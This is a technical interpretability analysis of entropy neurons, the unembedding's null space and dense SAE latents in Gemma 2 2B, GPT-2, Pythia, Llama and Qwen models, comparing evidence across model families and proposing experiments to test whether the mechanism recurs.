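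### Telling the signals apart

Four tests would help identify what an aligned latent carries. They have to be combined, because a sink signal and an entropy signal can give the same result on any one of them.

| Test | Sink vector on the first token | Tag from a sink | Signal from last-layer entropy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the latent active? | Almost only on the first token | On tokens that attend to the sink | On many tokens, depending on the context |
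| What happens to attention if the direction is removed in an earlier layer? | Less attention goes to the first token | Attention changes if later heads use the tag | Little or nothing |
| What happens to entropy if the direction is removed after layer 25? | It changes only at the first position | It changes if the tag is long enough | It changes |
| Does freezing the final scale cancel that change? | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |

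The first test requires an SAE whose training data included first tokens, because otherwise its activations on them mean little. The test also helps explain why a latent might have no effect on entropy. Tokens no longer interact after the last attention block, so a component on the first token affects only the prediction at that position. If Sun and colleagues used contexts of 1,024 tokens, their 10,000-token sample had only about ten first tokens, too few for an effect to show in the overall distribution.

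The second test has to be run in earlier layers, where the change can still affect attention heads. Researchers could remove the direction from the stream after layer 20, for example, and run the remaining layers twice, once normally and once with all attention weights held at their original values. Any effect that disappears in the second run must depend on changes in attention. They could also remove the direction from the first token alone, and then from all the other tokens, to separate the sink vector from the tags. Since the dense subspace changes sharply over the last few layers, a null result at layer 20 would not rule out a sink signal that uses a different direction there.

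A check based on the model's weights takes less compute. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) projects a latent's decoder vector through the next layer's query and key matrices. This shows whether the latent changes what a token attends to, or how much attention the token receives from others. No attention layer follows layer 25, but researchers could apply the method to layer 24 latents with similar decoder vectors.

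Freezing the normalization scale cancels most of the effect of any component in the null space, so it does not distinguish a sink signal from an entropy signal. It can only rule out latents that act mainly through a direct effect on the logits.

A latent could also look like both kinds of signal. Heads that copy from the context may attend to the sink when there is nothing to copy, which is often when the next token is hard to predict. Their tags would then be largest at those positions, and if the tags lay in the null space, they would raise entropy there through the scale. Researchers could test this by correlating each head's contribution to latent 14325's component with that head's attention to the first token.

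## Does the mechanism recur across model families?

The ablations of latent 14325 come from Gemma 2 2B, while the experiments on entropy neurons come from other models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* distinguishes four levels of universality: two models can produce the same outputs (functional), reach them by the same steps (algorithmic), hold similar information (representational), or have individual components that specialize in the same computation (implementation). Whether entropy regulation recurs is mainly a question about the algorithmic level, because two models could both adjust their confidence through a null space and the final normalization without having any matching neurons.

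The proposed steps amount to five claims, which researchers have tested in different models:

| Claim | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The unembedding has an effective null space | GPT-2 Small (Stolfo and colleagues); Llama 2 13B (Cancedda); seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B (Xu) | Sharp drop in GPT-2 Small; two or three near-zero directions in the Qwen3 models; no gap at the edge of the bottom 5% in any of Xu's models |
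| Some last-layer neurons write mainly into it | GPT-2 Small and Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B, Llama 2 7B (Stolfo and colleagues); GPT-2, Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B (Tighidet and colleagues) | A distinct group in all seven of the first set; candidates chosen by their weights in the second |
| Their effect is mostly scale-mediated | The same seven models (Stolfo and colleagues); GPT-2 with the division removed (Baroni and colleagues) | About 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2; 30 to 40% in Pythia and Gemma |
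| SAEs learn dense latents aligned with it | Gemma 2 2B (Sun and colleagues) | About 45 such latents in the last layer |
| Those latents change entropy | Gemma 2 2B (Sun and colleagues) | Clear for one antipodal pair |

No model appears in every row. The Gemma 2B in the rows on neurons is a first-generation Gemma model, so the argument from neurons to latents combines results from different models.

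Every unembedding has a bottom 1% of directions by singular value, so calling them a null space is informative only if those values are close to zero. Finding a group of neurons that write mainly into those directions is more informative, since a random vector has only about a tenth of its length there.

### Models trained from different seeds

The smallest change between two training runs is a different random seed, which sets the starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues studied this change to estimate how much individual neurons could have in common between models that differ more. They used 100 million tokens of text to compare five copies of GPT-2 Small and five of GPT-2 Medium, which Stanford researchers had trained from different seeds.

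For each neuron in one copy, they searched each of the other four copies for the neuron whose activation correlated with it most. Some neurons will match fairly well by chance, because there are tens of thousands of candidates. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search with random mixtures of each layer's neurons and subtracted the result. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Bigl(\max_j\,\rho^{(m)}_{ij}-\max_j\,\tilde\rho^{(m)}_{ij}\Bigr),$$

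where $\rho^{(m)}_{ij}$ is its correlation with neuron $j$ of copy $m$, and $\tilde\rho^{(m)}_{ij}$ is its correlation with mixture $j$. If the best neurons have an average correlation of 0.8 and the best mixtures 0.25, the excess is 0.55.

"Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models" counts a neuron as universal if its excess correlation is above 0.5. Only 1.23% of neurons in GPT-2 Medium qualified, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 Small and 1.26% in Pythia 160M. The paper considers whether larger models have fewer universal neurons, but Pythia 160M has the same width and number of layers as GPT-2 Small, so size can't be the whole reason.

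These percentages measure whether neurons in different models are active on the same inputs, so they are weak evidence of how common entropy regulation is. One model might lower confidence with a single neuron, while another might use two neurons that respond in different contexts. Neither of the two would correlate strongly with the single neuron, even though both models would use the same mechanism. The typical universal neuron is also usually inactive and occasionally very active, whereas Sun and colleagues describe the entropy directions from the earlier work as always active.

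Gurnee and colleagues say that one universal role of neurons is to change the entropy. But they show interventions on entropy neurons for only one seed of each model size and don't report those neurons' excess correlations. They have broader evidence for neurons that promote or suppress particular groups of tokens. They found that these neurons follow the same pattern across layers in all five seeds of GPT-2 Medium and in five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

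Combining papers partly makes up for the missing seeds. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and Medium, which were trained separately from Stanford's copies and on a different dataset. Entropy neurons have therefore appeared in two independent runs at each size. Neuron numbers don't correspond across runs, so neuron 945 in Stanford's copy has no particular connection with neuron 945 in OpenAI's model.

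### Five families, two levels of dependence on the scale

Comparing individual neurons across families is difficult because the models split text into different tokens. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by repeating their GPT-2 Small analysis within each model. In all seven models, they found a group of last-layer neurons that write mostly into the null space, and these neurons depended on the scale more than other neurons did.

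The scale-mediated share for this group was about 80% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. The share in GPT-2 Medium is unclear, because one appendix gives the high figure for GPT-2 in general and another only for GPT-2 Small. Experiments by Baroni and colleagues suggest it is high, since GPT-2 Medium's strongest entropy neurons had no effect once the division was removed.

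Sampling error probably doesn't explain the split. The ablations used 25,600 tokens for GPT-2 Small and Pythia 410M, and 7,680 for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B. Each pair has one model with a high share and one with a low share.

In Llama 2 7B, entropy neurons also function similarly to those in GPT-2 Small. Stolfo and colleagues replaced each last-layer neuron's activation with its mean on 4,000 tokens and recorded how often the most probable token changed. Replacing the activations of scale-dependent neurons changed the entropy but rarely the most probable token. When a passage repeated, entropy neurons were among the last-layer neurons whose activation changed most, as in GPT-2 Small.

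With shares of 30 to 40%, Pythia and Gemma 2B don't fit the claim that entropy neurons act mostly through the scale. The gap between the groups is also larger than it may look. If the two routes push the loss in the same direction and their effects add, a share of 80% means the scale contributes four times as much as the direct route, while a share of 35% means it contributes about half as much.

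The difference need not lie in the neurons. Suppose a neuron adds a small vector $m$ to the final vector $x$. Leaving aside LayerNorm's mean and bias, the logits change by approximately

$$\delta z\approx\frac{\tilde W_U\,m}{s(x)}-\frac{x\cdot m}{\|x\|^2}\,z.$$

The first term is the direct effect, which depends on how close to zero the unembedding maps $m$. The second is the effect through the scale, which depends on how far $m$ points along the vector already there. Adding to that vector in a null direction changes the scale much more if the vector already has a large component in that direction. The same neuron could have a high share in one model and a low share in another just because earlier layers write more into the first model's null space. Measuring both terms in each family would show whether the neurons or the rest of the model account for the difference.

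Pythia may also depend more on other ways of adjusting confidence. In Pythia 1B, ablating token-frequency neurons and ablating entropy neurons had similar effects on the distance between the model's prediction and the overall token frequencies. In GPT-2 Small, ablating entropy neurons had a much larger effect than ablating token-frequency neurons. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that entropy neurons may play the more important role in GPT-2 Small. The comparison covers only two models and one measure, so it is weak evidence of how the two types of neuron share this role in general.

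The neuron results are good evidence that training often produces neurons that use this route, in models with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. They do not show that it is the main way language models control confidence. The closest relative of Gemma 2 2B in the study is in the group with low shares. If Gemma 2 2B resembles that model, its entropy neurons also have large direct effects, and a comparison with GPT-2 Small would make the link to latent 14325 seem clearer than it is.

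### Design features that might explain the difference

Stolfo and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and training settings explain the unequal shares. Public descriptions of the models allow a rough check. A model has tied embeddings if it uses the same matrix to convert tokens to vectors at the input and vectors to logits at the output.

| Model | Scale-mediated share | Final normalization | Tied embeddings | Vocabulary divided by width |
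|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | about 80% | LayerNorm | yes | 65 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 80% | RMSNorm | no | 8 |
| Phi-2 | about 80% | LayerNorm | no | 20 |
| Pythia 410M | 30–40% | LayerNorm | no | 49 |
| Pythia 1B | 30–40% | LayerNorm | no | 25 |
| Gemma 2B | 30–40% | RMSNorm | yes | 125 |

None of these features separates the two groups. Each group includes both versions of the final normalization and both tied and untied embeddings.

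Tying the input embedding to the unembedding could still matter. If tokens' unembedding vectors barely differ along some direction, their tied input embeddings barely differ there either, apart from the effect of folding in the gain. The stream then starts with almost the same component along that direction for every token, which leaves that direction free for later layers to use. With untied embeddings, the input matrix can put information about the current token there. But GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B both have tied embeddings and very different shares, so tying isn't enough to produce a high share.

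The ratio of vocabulary size to model width might matter, because a model with more tokens per dimension benefits more from using every direction to tell them apart. If so, models with higher ratios should have weaker null spaces. The models with the lowest and highest ratios, Llama 2 7B (8) and Gemma 2B (125), fit this pattern. GPT-2 Small doesn't, since it has the clearest null space of all the models but a higher ratio than either Pythia model.

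Dropout is the explanation with the most direct evidence, because it lowered the smallest singular values in a matched pair of Pythia 160M models. The settings in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* also fit, with a dropout rate of 0.1 for the GPT-2 copies and zero for the standard Pythia 160M. Llama 2 7B may be an exception, since its published training settings mention weight decay but not dropout. If Meta trained it without dropout, its high scale-mediated share shows that dropout isn't necessary.

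Even a feature that matched the shares perfectly would be weak evidence, because there are only five families, three with high shares and two with low ones. A yes-or-no feature assigned to the families by coin flips would have a 1 in 16 chance of reproducing that split, in one direction or the other. With five such features, the chance that at least one would do so is 28%.

Comparing models that differ in only one setting would be more informative. Two Pythia models that differ only in dropout already exist, but Stolfo and colleagues compared only the singular values of their unembeddings. Repeating the ablations on both models would show whether dropout also changes the share of the neurons' effect that is mediated by the normalization scale.

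### Two complications in Gemma 2

Gemma 2's cap on the final logits can't explain the low share in Gemma 2B, which is a first-generation model and has no such cap. The cap does affect what to expect in Gemma 2 2B. Suppose two tokens have uncapped logits of 20 and 10, and a longer final vector shrinks both by 10%. Without a cap, the gap between them would fall by 1. With the cap, it falls by about 0.47, from 7.84 to 7.37, so the same rescaling changes the log-odds between these two tokens about half as much. The cap reduces the effect much less for logits well inside it.

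Gemma 2's extra RMSNorm after each MLP further complicates tests on its neurons. Suppose the last MLP's combined output has a visible part of length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular part of length 4 in the null space. The total length rises from 3 to 5. Leaving aside the learned gain, the extra normalization then shrinks the visible part to three fifths of what it would be without the neuron. The neuron thus weakens the contributions of the layer's other neurons to the prediction even before the final normalization.

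Freezing the final scale does not undo this change, so the usual test would count it as a direct effect. A Gemma 2 neuron that writes only into the null space could therefore have a low scale-mediated share. To compare that share with those for GPT-2 or Llama 2, researchers would have to run the ablation with the final scale frozen, then with the MLP's scale frozen as well. The latent experiments don't have this problem, because Sun and colleagues changed the residual stream after the last MLP had written to it.

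### Newer and post-trained models

Most evidence on newer models concerns their weights. In Llama-3-8B, Tighidet and colleagues found neurons that write into the unembedding's effective null space and whose effects vary little across the logits. But these neurons have relatively small output weights, so they may have little effect through the normalization scale. Ablating them with and without the scale frozen would test this.

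*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* also reports entropy neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama 2 7B. However, its method selects the ten top-ranked neurons, so it would return ten "entropy neurons" for any model. The study does show that the selected neurons are stable through post-training. For each neuron, it divided the size of the output weights by the absolute logarithm of the neuron's LogitVar. The average difference in this ratio between the base and post-trained versions was generally below 1% of the ratio's average value.

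The Qwen3 models are a promising place to look for entropy neurons because Xu found that their smallest singular values come from coordinates where the final normalization's gain is almost zero. RMSNorm computes the scale before it applies the gain, so a large value at such a coordinate shrinks all the other coordinates and then almost vanishes before the unembedding. A neuron that wrote only to these coordinates would be a nearly ideal entropy neuron. Xu tested directions rather than individual neurons, so the results don't show whether Qwen3 has such neurons.

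The question is more interesting for post-trained models because post-training changes confidence a great deal. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy of the answers and raised the confidence the models stated in words, on every model and benchmark tested. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the Llama model's stated confidence rose from 49.2% to 90.4%, while its accuracy stayed at 82.2%. Stated confidence is generated text, so the entropy of the answer choices is the more relevant measure here.

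A simple measurement would show whether the null space has anything to do with this increase. Let $q$ be the share of the final vector's squared length that lies in the effective null space. In terms of $q$, the softmax temperature that the null-space component sets is

$$T=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-q}}.$$

If instruction tuning reduced $q$ from 0.36 to 0.19 on the same questions, $T$ would fall from 1.25 to 1.11, making the model more confident. If $q$ stayed the same, the increase in confidence would have to come from changes in the visible part of the vector. The measurement requires no ablations and would work even if the neurons' output weights were identical before and after tuning.

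The mechanism might work differently in models trained to reason at length before answering, since their confidence may change over the course of an answer. Xu tested the post-trained version of Qwen3-8B, which can reason this way, but only on ordinary web text without its chat format. The results therefore don't cover text that the model generates while reasoning.

### Latents outside Gemma 2 2B

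Dense latents form antipodal pairs in both GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. An SAE would form such pairs whatever the lines they span represent, so the pairs are evidence of shared geometry but not of entropy regulation. Sun and colleagues tested the effect on entropy only in Gemma 2 2B, using one dictionary size and one sparsity setting for the layer they studied.

GPT-2 Small would be the natural second model. Sun and colleagues have trained an SAE on its last layer, layer 11, and found antipodal pairs there. That layer also contains the six entropy neurons, and the unembedding has a clear cutoff at 12 null directions. The model has no logit cap and no extra normalization after the MLP. Researchers could compute how much of each latent's decoder vector lies in the null directions, ablate the aligned latents with and without a frozen scale, and measure how much of the signal the six neurons write.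 These experiments could test all five claims in one model.

The alignment threshold would have to change for GPT-2 Small, however. The null space takes up 12 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small and 10 of 2,304 in Gemma 2 2B. A random vector therefore has about 12.5% of its length in GPT-2 Small's null space, compared with 6.6% in Gemma 2 2B. If a GPT-2 Small dictionary had 16,384 latents with random directions, about 30 would exceed the threshold of 0.2. A threshold of three times the chance level, as in the Gemma 2 2B analysis, would be about 0.38.

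A positive result in GPT-2 Small would not show whether the mechanism recurs in newer model families. Public SAEs also make it possible to test some of these. Llama Scope covers the layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models. Repeating the test with several SAEs for the same model would help distinguish differences between families from differences in how each SAE happened to divide the dense subspace.

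### Inference to larger models

Part of the mechanism follows from arithmetic. In a model of any size that normalizes its final vector immediately before a linear unembedding, adding length in directions the unembedding ignores makes the prediction less confident. Only experiments can show whether models learn to use this effect in training, and developers of the most capable closed models don't publish the weights or activations needed to run them.

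The existing tests show no steady trend with model size that could be extrapolated to larger models. Gurnee and colleagues studied models with hundreds of millions of parameters and name this as a limitation. Stolfo and colleagues tested models with up to 7 billion parameters. They found that the scale-mediated share was high in GPT-2 Small, the smallest model, low in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B, and high again in Phi-2 and in Llama 2 7B, the largest. Baroni and colleagues found that entropy neurons in GPT-2 XL behaved differently from those in the smaller GPT-2 models, so results may not carry over to a larger size even within one family.

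A wider model can more easily set aside directions for a null space. Twelve directions are 1.6% of GPT-2 Small's residual stream but only 0.1% of a stream with 12,288 dimensions. But a null space might also be less useful to larger models if they make fewer confident errors or have better ways of representing uncertainty. The present evidence doesn't establish which effect is greater.

It would therefore be premature to monitor a frontier model's confidence through a counterpart of latent 14325. Such a latent may not exist, and if it does, it may not act mainly through the normalization scale, or it may respond merely to repetition rather than to uncertainty. Gurnee and colleagues cite entropy neurons as a case where holding that scale fixed is an invalid approximation. Because these neurons occur in several families of small models, researchers who hold the scale fixed in a larger model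 should first check how much their results change when the model recomputes it.
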